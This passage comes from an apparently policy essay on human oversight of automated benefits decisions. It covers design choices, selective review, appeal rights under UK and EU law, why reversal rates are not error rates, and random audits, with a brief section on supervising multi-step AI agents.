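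The calculation doesn't help if the process rejects good software, as Flint rejected its pipe-finding tool under pressure from residents. Vendors can lobby a council too, and most voters will never claim housing support. It would partly help to ask the public the questions it is best placed to answer, such as whether software may accuse anyone of fraud and how many wrongful denials are as bad as one wrongful grant. The council could vote on those and on the pass mark before the test, with no say afterwards over whether the software passed. That would go against Green, who wants the completed justification approved, and residents could not refuse a system that passed a badly chosen test.

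Small agencies have the best reason to object to the staff time the test takes. If three panel members spend 20 minutes each on 4,000 files, the test takes 4,000 hours, or 12% of the time the example agency would spend on one year of routine review. An office with 5,000 claims a year needs the same sample size, but there 4,000 hours is equal to more than two years of routine review. The silent run can greatly reduce those hours. If the small office ran the software beside its officials on 2,000 claims, the panel would have to settle only about 244 disagreements, which would take 244 hours and still give a margin of about 1.5 points. Offices that buy the same software could also share one full test, as long as each did its own silent run, since payroll records that match properly in one office may not in another.

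## Oversight at the design stage and selective review

A panel can test whether the example agency's software meets a pass mark, but someone must first decide what the software should do and which claims it should leave to officials. Under design-stage oversight, people control a system's rules, data, thresholds and case routing instead of its individual decisions. For example, they would fix the payroll-matching rule instead of looking for its mistakes in each denial.

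### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts made a list for the designers of air traffic control of what people do well and what machines do well. He listed routine, repetitive work as a strength of machines and improvising as a strength of people. Engineers later nicknamed such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Crootof and colleagues think that lawmakers who require human review often reason from a list of what software and people each do well and badly. Software is fast and consistent but handles unusual cases badly, so lawmakers add a person who handles them well and expect to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap. The strengths don't simply add up, because combining a person and a machine changes the work each does. An official who used to decide claims now has to watch software decide them,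 and people are bad at staying vigilant. The agency can end up with a process as slow as its officials and as inflexible as its software.

One of their examples is the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had often gone wrong, so the captain used it in manual mode. This seemingly cautious move to more human control made the ship more dangerous, because it removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without realising it. The captain didn't know this. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide.

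*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) finds that laws can also backfire when they take people out of a task. In 1893 Congress required American railways to fit automatic couplers to freight cars, to protect the workers who joined the cars. In 1894 accidents killed one railway employee in 428 and injured one in 33. After the railways had complied, accidents killed one in 357 and injured one in 19. Jones blames lawmakers for ignoring how workers would behave around the new equipment. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because traffic and the reporting of injuries may also have changed.

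Jones's title refers to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that designers automate the easy tasks and leave operators with the hard ones, for which they are now out of practice. In the legal version of this irony, lawmakers add or remove a person to protect something and leave it less protected. One of Jones's five cases is Europe's right to a human decision. She worries that letting some people step outside a system that treats everyone alike will help those whom officials have always favoured. That is plausible, but she offers no data for it. Her cases include removing people as well as adding them, so they don't support automating everything either.

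Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and American rail safety rules are an example of this approach. Designers of certain automatic train controls must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give enough warning before the operator has to act, and put urgent information in the centre of the display. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how operators will perform, so that they can later compare these with experience. Similarly, if managers at a benefits office assume that officials catch 30% of the software's errors, they could record that figure and check it.

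Such regulation is expensive, and the examples the authors use as models come from fields where failures can kill people. The American nuclear regulator's guidelines on control-room design alone run to 563 pages. Rules for preventing train crashes are also easier to write than rules for protecting dignity, although a benefits office that wants fewer wrongful denials can at least count them. The authors accept that adding a person may not be worth the effort.

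Making somebody responsible for the whole system also helps. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it required providers to design for oversight and users to follow the manual, but made nobody responsible for how design and use worked together. The adopted Act narrows this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained overseers.

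### What designers decide

An agency cannot tell a good override from a bad one until it defines an error. For example, software may count a month of overtime worked just before a job loss, while a lenient official disregards it. The official is wrong if the law counts that month, but the software is wrong if the law counts usual income.

Designers also have to weigh wrongful denials against wrongful grants. The two are linked, because software that refuses more ineligible people will usually refuse more eligible ones as well. Let *p* be the estimated chance that a claimant is eligible, and let *w* be the number of wrongful grants that would be as bad as one wrongful denial. Denying the claim does an expected harm of *p* × *w*, and granting it does an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Granting is therefore better when

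*p* > 1/(1 + *w*).

If a wrongful denial and a wrongful grant are equally bad, *w* is 1 and the software should deny anyone whose chance of qualifying is below 50%, including the 5,000 people at the example agency to whom it gives a 40% chance. If a wrongful denial is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, granting all 5,000 claims does less harm than denying them all. Programmers who choose a 50% cut-off set *w* at 1, even if they never discuss it. Accuracy tests cannot determine *w*, so it belongs among the questions for a public vote.

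Which facts the software uses matters as much as the cut-off. Software that relies on payroll records alone will repeat every mistake in them. If it also compared the name and address on the record with those on the claim, it could detect some mismatches and request a pay slip. Designers must also decide when the software should abstain, passing the claim to an official without giving an answer. They might have it abstain when records are missing, addresses conflict, or the illness barely appears in the training data.

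People at different levels need different powers to correct the system. Crootof and colleagues suggest that diagnostic software might respond differently to a doctor who reports one error, the head of a practice who has seen a pattern of errors, and hospital managers who decide when doctors should use it. At the example agency, an official could correct one claimant's payroll record, a team leader could suspend the matching rule, and the agency's head could withdraw the software.

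The law may not hold designers responsible for any of these choices. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that American liability law lets AI developers avoid responsibility for harm by limiting their liability in contracts and by arguing that the person using or supervising the system made the mistake. She would shift liability to the "humans outside the loop", who select the data and design and test the system. Her argument concerns private developers, and claims against a government follow different rules. But giving designers the same incentive would help a benefits office, where the people who can fix the payroll matching are rarely the ones who sign the denials.

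### Reviewing some claims and not others

Case routing, or choosing which cases people review, is the design decision that most directly replaces a review mandate. The simplest rule for selective review at the example agency is to check every denial and no grants. The table assumes that each claim takes 20 minutes to review and that the reviewer is the harmful one from the break-even test, who corrects 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. The last column covers only the 5,000 denials where the software estimates a 40% chance that the claimant is eligible.

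| | No review | Every claim | All 30,000 denials | 5,000 uncertain denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| Errors made | 0 | 1,900 | 540 | 60 |
| Wrongful denials left | 3,000 | 3,460 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Wrongful grants left | 2,000 | 1,940 | 2,540 | 2,060 |
| Total errors | 5,000 | 5,400 | 4,640 | 4,460 |
| Staff hours | 0 | 33,333 | 10,000 | 1,667 |

The officials make the agency more accurate when they check only denials, but less accurate when they check every decision. They are 15 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. For review to improve accuracy, that ratio must exceed 9 for denials and 34 for grants. Checking the grants takes 23,333 hours and corrects 600 errors, but introduces 1,360 wrongful denials.

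Reviewing only the uncertain denials leaves the fewest errors, but 1,000 eligible people among the 25,000 whom the software confidently denies would stay wrongly denied. Reviewing those 25,000 denials as well would correct 300 of the wrongful denials and create 480 wrongful grants. Leaving aside the extra 8,333 hours, that is worthwhile if a wrongful denial is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful grant. The agency therefore has to choose *w* before it can choose its routing rule.

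These figures assume that officials do equally well on every kind of claim, and they will probably do worse on uncertain ones. Even so, review would reduce errors among those 5,000 claims unless officials wrongly changed more than 20% of the correct decisions. Having the software abstain, so that officials decide these claims without seeing its answer, might be better still. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. Review leaves 1,460 errors in this group, so abstaining is better if officials working alone would get fewer than about 29% of the claims wrong.

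Germany's tax code has a more elaborate routing rule. Since a 2016 reform, tax offices may issue an assessment entirely by software if nothing in the case calls for an official. A risk management system picks out doubtful returns for officials to examine. According to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Jahresbericht 2020 Nr. 04 Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit office, the system must also select enough cases at random for a full examination. Officials may not limit their examination of those cases to the points the software has flagged.

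Reviewing random cases helps the agency find errors that the risk rules miss. If the example agency reviewed only denials, managers would not learn that some of its grants were wrong. A random 2% of the grants would be 1,400 claims, about 40 of them wrongful, and officials could check them all in about 470 hours. Random review also partly answers Bainbridge's point about lost practice, because officials who saw only the strangest claims would forget what an ordinary one looks like.

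Canada's immigration department sorts cases by outcome instead. Its software can approve some applications, but officers make the refusals. This suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. Like the example agency's rule of reviewing denials, it misses wrongful approvals if nobody samples the approvals. An officer who receives an application may also guess that the software found something wrong with it and start by looking for reasons to refuse. Mixing in randomly chosen cases, without telling officers which they are, would make that guess less reliable.

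Routing also affects whether reviewers find the work tolerable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. Some also preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason to select cases by a stated rule instead of letting reviewers choose. The workshops recorded how people experienced the work, so they can't show which approach caught the most errors.

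### Objections to governing by design

Designers cannot foresee every unusual case, and software can recognize one only if something in the data shows that it is unusual. The woman whose payroll record belongs to another worker may look like an ordinary person with too much income, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to an official could miss her. A rule that sends every denial to an official would include her. It therefore catches some mistakes that the designers did not anticipate, and it does not depend on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty.

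The German tax code also addresses this objection. Taxpayers can use a special field on the return to explain anything they think needs individual attention, and an entry there is itself a reason for an official to handle the case. With a similar field, the woman in the benefits office could write that she had never worked for the employer listed in her record. This would help her only if she knew which employer was listed, but it would let claimants point out exceptions before a decision instead of relying entirely on designers to anticipate them.

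A rule that routes cases to human reviewers can itself discriminate, as the Dutch tax office's use of nationality did. It can also produce data that seem to justify it. Suppose 3% of the example agency's grants are wrongful among both salaried and self-employed people, but officials check 1,000 grants to self-employed people and only 100 to salaried people. If they catch every mistake, they will find 30 among the self-employed and three among the salaried. A model that learned from those totals would treat self-employed people as the greater risk and send still more of them for checking. Random selection corrects this if designers use the randomly selected cases and compare rates of wrongful grants instead of totals.

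Even a rule that improves accuracy can divide people into a fast queue and a slow one. Suppose the software settles 70,000 grants at once each year and holds 30,000 proposed denials for officials. If only six reviewers are available, they can check 27,000 a year, and by the end of the first year a new claim in their queue waits about 41 days. Suppose also that one claimant in 20 is self-employed, and that the software holds 68% of self-employed people's claims and 28% of salaried people's because self-employed people's records are less complete. These rates produce the 30,000 held claims, and they make a self-employed person more than twice as likely to join the slow queue, whether eligible or not.

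That is still better than putting all 100,000 people in the slow queue, so it is a weak argument for reviewing every claim. It does strongly support publishing waiting times by group. It also gives the agency a reason to assign some of the staff time it saves to the held claims, since a seventh reviewer would be enough to clear the queue.

Outsiders find it harder to see a design choice than a signature on a decision. The German tax code forbids tax offices to publish details of the risk management system where doing so could endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax, since people who knew the rules could stay just inside them. Secrecy is reasonable for the threshold that triggers a check on a deduction, but it also hides choices the public should be able to debate. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the state tax office set the random share at 3% and cut it to 2% from the 2018 tax year, in line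 with the other states. This single change removed a third of the random examinations, and few taxpayers would have noticed it without the auditors' report.

An agency can keep its fraud triggers secret and still publish how it weighs the two kinds of mistake, how many cases it selects at random, and how often it sends cases from each group to officials. The auditors would need to see the rest. Supporters of routine review can fairly object that a claimant can at least ask whether a person read her file, while very few claimants could judge a routing rule.

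### Systems that take many steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without separate instructions for each. At the example agency, an agent might request pay slips, write to an employer, update the file and draft a decision. If it took 40 steps per claim and an official spent 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 20 minutes a claim, or 33,333 hours a year. This would cost the agency as much as reviewing every claim, but the official would make 40 quick checks instead of reading the claim properly once.

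Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, messages and records faster than anyone can review them. People who use and oversee agents for a long time lose the skills they need to supervise them. The paper is a review and an argument, and some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own experience.

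Mitchell and her co-authors argue that someone has to supervise an agent while it works, because testing before launch cannot list every sequence of actions it might take. This is a stronger form of the objection about unforeseen cases, since income-checking software does the same few things each time and an agent does not. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and help users follow what the agent is doing, and they want employers to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. These measures would improve review, and all of them depend on how the system and the work around it are designed.

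*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the view that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. An agent could request a pay slip by itself but would need an official's approval to stop a payment. The document also recommends relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if the agency counts the right thing, but a short clean record is weak evidence of reliability for a system that takes so many steps. After 1,000 steps without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 12,000 errors a year at four million steps a year.

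The timing of an approval matters as much as the number of approvals. If an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this notification rather than control. Control means the person can inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the work, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state. The paper finds that human involvement often seems most valuable at decision boundaries and when something unusual happens. But the cases it draws on don't establish how often an agent should stop and ask, especially when one person supervises many agents at once.

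## Appeal on request in place of routine review

Routing rules can miss a claim that looks ordinary, such as that of the woman whose payroll record was misread, but she is well placed to spot the mistake herself. Critics of routine review would let the software's denial take effect and have an official review it if she appeals, when she can submit evidence the software didn't have.

### The steps of a contestable decision

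Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. In the woman's case, an effective challenge takes six steps, and her appeal can fail at any of them.

| Step | What the woman needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter about the denial and her right to object | She misses the deadline, as many people did in Michigan |
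| Reasons | The income figure, the limit and the employer's name on the payroll record | She can't tell which fact to dispute |
| A way to object | A form or phone line that accepts her pay slips | Nobody sees her evidence |
| A decision-maker with power | An official or tribunal able to grant the claim | She gets sympathy and the same answer |
| A deadline | A reply within, say, 30 days | The appeal outlasts her savings |
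| A remedy | Payment from the date she applied, and a corrected record | She wins but stays unpaid, or the software denies her again next year |

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a similar sequence that Lyons and colleagues set out in 2021. It starts with the decision, continues with notice, an explanation and a way to object, and ends when a review begins. Because it ends there, an agency could follow it exactly and still take a year to answer.

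Explanation is only one step in challenging a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They understand the decision but can't verify the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart analysed 168 legal cases and concluded that challengers need two things: access to the evidence, and liability rules under which that evidence counts. People who go to court are unusual, but the same problem arises with an ordinary denial letter. "Your income is above the limit" fully explains the woman's denial but gives her nothing to check.

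An appeal also lets the claimant add evidence, such as pay slips that contradict the payroll record, whereas routine reviewers usually see only the file the software used. This is the best reason to expect more from appeals than from routine checks, but it depends on officials accepting facts the software wasn't built to consider, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends for government systems. If the law counts usual income, for example, a claimant must be able to argue that a month of overtime was unusual, even if the software has no field for it.

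### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the American law professors Kaminski and Urban, makes the fullest argument for an individual right to appeal. Most American proposals for regulating AI target whole systems through measures such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban support those measures but would add a right modelled on due process, the principle that people can answer a decision that seriously affects them. They regard the right to challenge such decisions as a core principle of the rule of law and would apply it to private companies as well as governments. Appeals can correct mistakes, hold decision-makers to consistent standards and make a system more legitimate.

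An audit can't replace the right on its own. It might show that 10% of the example agency's denials are wrong, but the woman would still have no money unless somebody reopened her case.

Kaminski and Urban accept that appeals against software face particular difficulties. Some systems are hard to understand, and reviewers who trust machines too much may be biased against people who challenge them. Appeals also use up some of the money that automation was meant to save. To help lawmakers choose a procedure, they sort appeals along two axes. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as deadlines and forms, while a contestation standard creates the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. Either kind can cover procedure alone, or can also give people substantive grounds for winning. The four combinations might look like this at the example agency:

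| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The claimant has 60 days to object on a set form, and an official replies within 30 | The same, and the agency must cancel a denial if it can't show that the payroll record is hers |
| Standard | The claimant may contest a denial, and the agency designs the process | The claimant may contest a denial based on inaccurate data, and the agency designs the process |

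Kaminski and Urban compare four existing procedures, including disputes over credit card charges and the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions. The GDPR right comes close to a bare standard. When Kaminski and Urban wrote, regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what the right was or how to implement it.

Benefits claimants would do best if the law set out both the procedure and the grounds for appeal in detail. An agency that designs its own appeals can make them hard to use, as happened when Robodebt letters omitted a contact number. Procedure alone is also weak when the rule itself is unjust. Dutch parents had a working appeal system and lost in it for years. The disadvantage of detailed rules is that lawmakers must foresee the disputes. They can reduce the risk of missing some by fixing the deadlines and the burden of proof and stating the grounds more broadly.

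### How the law has moved review to the appeal stage

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced Articles 22A to 22D to replace the article that restricted solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions. According to the law firm Littler, the restriction now applies only to significant decisions that rest at least partly on special category data, which includes information about health. A benefits office can therefore automate denials of housing support more freely than denials of disability benefit.

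The office must still give the claimant four safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets them out in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). An organisation must give people information about the decision and let them put their point of view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The reviewer needs training, access to the original data and the authority to change the decision, and must consider any evidence the person adds. The organisation has one month to act, plus two more if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

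The ICO distinguishes this "human intervention", which follows the decision when someone asks for it, from "human involvement" before the decision. Spot checks don't count as intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review. But the four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If an official has taken a meaningful part in a denial, the claimant can't use these articles to demand a review, though benefits law may give her a separate appeal. Her access to the safeguards therefore depends on what counts as meaningful, and in a draft impact assessment the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. If an organisation wrongly treats a glance at her file as meaningful involvement, she could lose her right to have someone read her pay slips.

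The guidance isn't binding law. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making* (2026). Employers still seem to fall short. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO studied more than 30 of them and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight.

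The EU takes a similar approach to social media and other online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform may use software to remove a post or suspend an account. Users can then complain to the platform, which must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Users can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

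Lawyers disagree about how much human work that phrase requires. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that nobody has to read every complaint. They cite a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems", not of each complaint. They would have well-paid experts study representative samples, and give people who stand to lose a whole account a real conversation with a human. The wording of the Act's article, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, is good evidence for the opposing view, because it attaches both conditions to the reasoned decisions that platforms send to complainants. Griffin and Stallman's approach is sensible for a hidden comment, but it would not help a benefits claimant whose case fell outside the sample.

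The European Commission's preliminary findings treat accessible reporting and robust appeals as core obligations for platforms, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms now publish figures on more appeals than any benefits office does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2%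 at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

Few users complain about moderation decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million such decisions by eight large platforms in the same six months. TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which received most of the group's complaints, handled about 38 million complaints, or six for every 100 decisions by all eight. The comparison is rough, because users can also complain about posts that a platform left up. Trujillo and colleagues also found inconsistent or incomplete reporting by every platform.

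It is misleading to call the reversal rate, as Maynard does, the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". The trade site Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in that half-year, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct. If 2.4% of all those removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.7 million mistakes. Yet it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7 million. The two figures must cover different sets of decisions, and neither reliably measures how often TikTok is wrong.

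Even perfect data on appeals would barely narrow the possible range of the error rate. Suppose 300 of the example agency's 30,000 denied claimants appeal, and flawless reviewers reverse 240 of the denials. The reversal rate is 80%, but it doesn't show how many of the 29,700 people who didn't appeal were eligible. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 240 (0.8%), if none of them were eligible, to 29,940 (99.8%), if all of them were.

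The rate at which appeals succeed depends on who appeals and on the procedure. Maynard found only 14,989 out-of-court disputes against platforms in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The independent bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. He couldn't tell whether the cases that reached that stage were unusually strong or the platforms had been too lenient in reviewing their own decisions.

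Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation for much of the platforms' poor record, which is that they often don't send the disputed content. The centre, one of these independent bodies, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, and 88% went against the platform. But 7,378 of these were default decisions, made in the user's favour because the platform hadn't sent the content. When the centre's staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

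The outcomes of benefits appeals vary just as widely. The Australian tribunal ruled against the government in about two-thirds of the Robodebt cases it heard on income averaging, while the second review of American disability claims changes fewer than 10% of findings. Neither figure measures how many of the original decisions were wrong.

An agency can also change its reversal rate without improving its first decisions. It could tell reviewers to reject more appeals, or make the form so difficult that only the strongest cases get through. Frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system, as the ICO rightly says, but a low rate is not reassuring unless the agency knows something about the people who didn't appeal.

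### Huq's warning

Huq objects that appeals can make decisions worse. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay for a general audience, he discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its school exams in 2020 and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students from coursework and past data. Huq imagines that most of the complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. Some of these parents would persuade a reviewer to raise the grade, which would increase the total number of errors.

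To see when this happens, suppose reviewers at the example agency reverse 80% of the wrongful denials that people appeal and mistakenly reverse 10% of the correct ones. The table compares two patterns of appeals.

| | Wrongly denied people appeal more often | Rightly denied people appeal more often |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 3,000 wrongly denied who appeal | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the 27,000 rightly denied who appeal | 5% | 10% |
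| Appeals | 1,650 | 2,850 |
| Wrongful denials corrected | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongful grants created | 135 | 270 |
| Wrongful denials left | 2,760 | 2,880 |
| Total errors, from 5,000 before | 4,895 | 5,150 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 23% | 14% |

Appeals remove 105 errors in one case and add 150 in the other, although the reviewers are equally good in both. The software's denials are wrong 10% of the time in both cases, so neither appeal success rate can be used to infer that error rate.

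The break-even test for routine review also explains this result. The threshold for denials is still nine, so appeals help only if a wrongful denial is more than nine times as likely to end in a reversal as a correct one. Once a case reaches the reviewers, they are eight times as likely to reverse a wrongful denial as a correct one. If wrongly denied people are also twice as likely to appeal as rightly denied people, the overall ratio is 16, and if they are half as likely, it is 4. With these reviewers, wrongly denied people must be at least 12.5% more likely to appeal than rightly denied people for appeals to break even.

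Huq's warning is therefore arithmetically correct, but whether it applies depends on who appeals and what evidence they bring. He supports it with many studies in which adding human judgement to a statistical tool led to more mistakes. The people in those studies mostly had no new evidence, and neither would a parent who only thinks a predicted grade is too low. A benefits claimant with pay slips does have new evidence. Claimants also know their own income, so those wrongly denied have a reason to appeal more often than others.

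Appeals are a less reliable way to find wrongful denials when the rules are complicated. Someone who doesn't know that the law disregards certain income may accept a wrongful denial, while a confident claimant who is over the income limit may appeal. An agency could check how often this happens by having a panel review random samples of cases from people who appealed and people who didn't.

Even in the second case, appeals may be worth having. They correct 120 wrongful denials and create 270 wrongful grants, which is a good exchange if the public considers a wrongful denial more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Appeals also take less staff time. At 20 minutes each, the 1,650 appeals in the first case take 550 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for checking every denial. But checking every denial left 2,100 wrongful denials, while appeals leave 2,760. Critics who offer appeals as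 a substitute have to show that many more wrongly denied people would use them.

### Objections and ways to meet them

An obvious objection is that appeals put the work on the people the software has harmed. In the better of the two cases, 90% of wrongly denied people never appeal, and many will have neither the time nor the confidence to do so. A one-step request would help. The ICO notes that people who challenge a decision often exercise several rights at once, so a claimant could use one message to ask for a human reviewer, give their side and attach a document. The denial letter could include a box to tick beside the words "I have never worked for this employer". If this tripled both appeal rates, to 30% and 15%, the agency would correct 720 wrongful denials and create 405 wrongful grants, in 1,650 hours of work.

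Making appeals easy to request also attracts weak ones. The DSA lets platforms suspend users who keep sending unfounded complaints, and Maynard reports that YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in half a year. A benefits office shouldn't copy this, because the threat of a penalty would probably deter the nervous claimants it most needs to hear from.

People with equally good cases may also appeal at different rates. Suppose half of the 3,000 wrongly denied people are comfortable with official forms, and 18% of that half appeal, while only 2% of the other half do. The overall rate is still 10%, but the first group wins 216 appeals and the second wins 24. Huq expects this pattern and thinks it could concentrate the remaining errors among disadvantaged groups.

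Automatic referral avoids this problem by sending some denials to an official without a request. The example agency could refer every claim in which the claimant's form and the payroll record name different employers. This is selective review, so critics who accept it concede that appeals alone are not enough.

The agency could also send every failed appeal to a tribunal, so that nobody has to appeal twice, but this would be hard to do well. In the better case, officials reject 1,275 appeals, of which only 60 are from eligible people. To reduce errors, a tribunal would have to be more than 20 times as likely to reverse those 60 rejections as the other 1,215. It makes more sense to refer the cases that depend on a disputed rule, so that the tribunal can settle the rule for everyone.

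People can also be harmed while they wait for an appeal. A UK organisation that takes the full three months over a complex request would leave a benefits claimant unpaid for that time, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. One response is to keep paying benefits until the appeal ends, much as American credit card law lets a customer withhold a disputed charge while the card company investigates.

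Paying people during an appeal is a strong proposal for those whose existing benefit the software would stop, because their payments continue. It costs more for new claims. At $500 a fortnight, a 30-day appeal costs about $1,070 per person, or $1.4 million a year for the 1,350 rightly denied people who appeal. The payments would also give ineligible people a reason to appeal. If their appeal rate rose from 5% to 10% and the rate among wrongly denied people stayed at 10%, reviewers would create 270 errors and correct 240. The agency could pay new claimants during an appeal only if they send a document that contradicts the record.

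A claimant may also win an appeal and get nothing. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent the relevant content in so few cases that it could examine fewer than 150. It could rule for most of the other users by default, but its rulings don't bind the platforms, which don't consistently say whether they have carried them out. Frustrated users complain every week. A default rule would be more useful in a benefits office with a binding deadline, where an agency that couldn't show within 30 days that the payroll record belonged to the claimant would have to pay. That would also put the burden of proof on the operator, where *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues it belongs.

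Individual appeals work badly when one fault affects many people. If faulty payroll matching causes 1,000 of the wrongful denials, 10% of those claimants appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed, the appeals will correct 80 denials and leave 920 in place. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. Under such a right, a claimants' organisation could challenge the matching rule itself, and the remedy would be to recheck every denial that relied on it.

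Someone would first have to notice the pattern, and individual appeals can help. Landau and colleagues value contestability partly because it can reveal systemic errors. If the example agency recorded why it reversed each denial, the payroll fault would account for 80 of 375 reversals, or more than a fifth. A claimants' organisation could act on that figure if the agency published it, but could not learn the cause from the overall reversal rate.

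None of these changes affects the 2,000 wrongful grants, since someone who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal. Social media companies get challenges in both directions because the victims of a bad post can ask for its removal. People who wanted a platform to remove something brought 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, and its staff sided with them in 63% of the cases they examined. If a benefits office let neighbours challenge one another's payments, it would be acting on gossip from people who can't see the file. Random checks of cases that nobody has appealed are a much better way to find wrongful grants.

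## Auditing the whole caseload instead of each case

In an institutional audit, people with the power to demand changes examine a system's decisions as a whole, by sampling them or studying the records. Random checks don't depend on anyone complaining, because the auditors choose the cases. A random sample can also show how often the software is wrong, which override rates and appeals can't.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American constitutional law already implies a duty to measure errors. When courts judge whether an agency's procedure is fair, they consider the risk that it will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit, and an agency that has never counted its mistakes doesn't know how large that risk is. Lawsuits rarely reveal it. In a federal case over MiDAS, the claimants could not sue as a class because their circumstances differed, so only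 four plaintiffs remained. The outcome depended on the wording of the notices, and the judges never decided how the agency should have designed and supervised the software. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue similarly about civil courts in *The New Due Process*. Because many people in those courts have no lawyer, they argue, due process has to cover how courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, as well as the procedures available to people able to use them.

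### How an audit works

At the example agency, an audit would have four steps.

1. Auditors draw claims at random from all the year's decisions, including those nobody has appealed.
2. Qualified people decide each claim again without seeing the software's answer. They can ask the claimant for missing pay slips.
3. The auditors compare the two sets of answers and calculate separate error rates for denials, for grants and for different groups of claimants.
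4. The agency corrects the mistakes, and takes wider action if an error rate passes a level that it set in advance.

The auditors hide the software's answer from the people who decide the cases again, so that it can't sway them. The agency could use a panel of three, like the one that tested the software before launch. Unlike the earlier panel, this one would check decisions the agency has actually made, so it could detect faults that appeared after launch.

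### How many claims to check

To measure an error rate *p* within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the auditors need about 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*)/*m*² claims. For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, that is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² ≈ 1,825.

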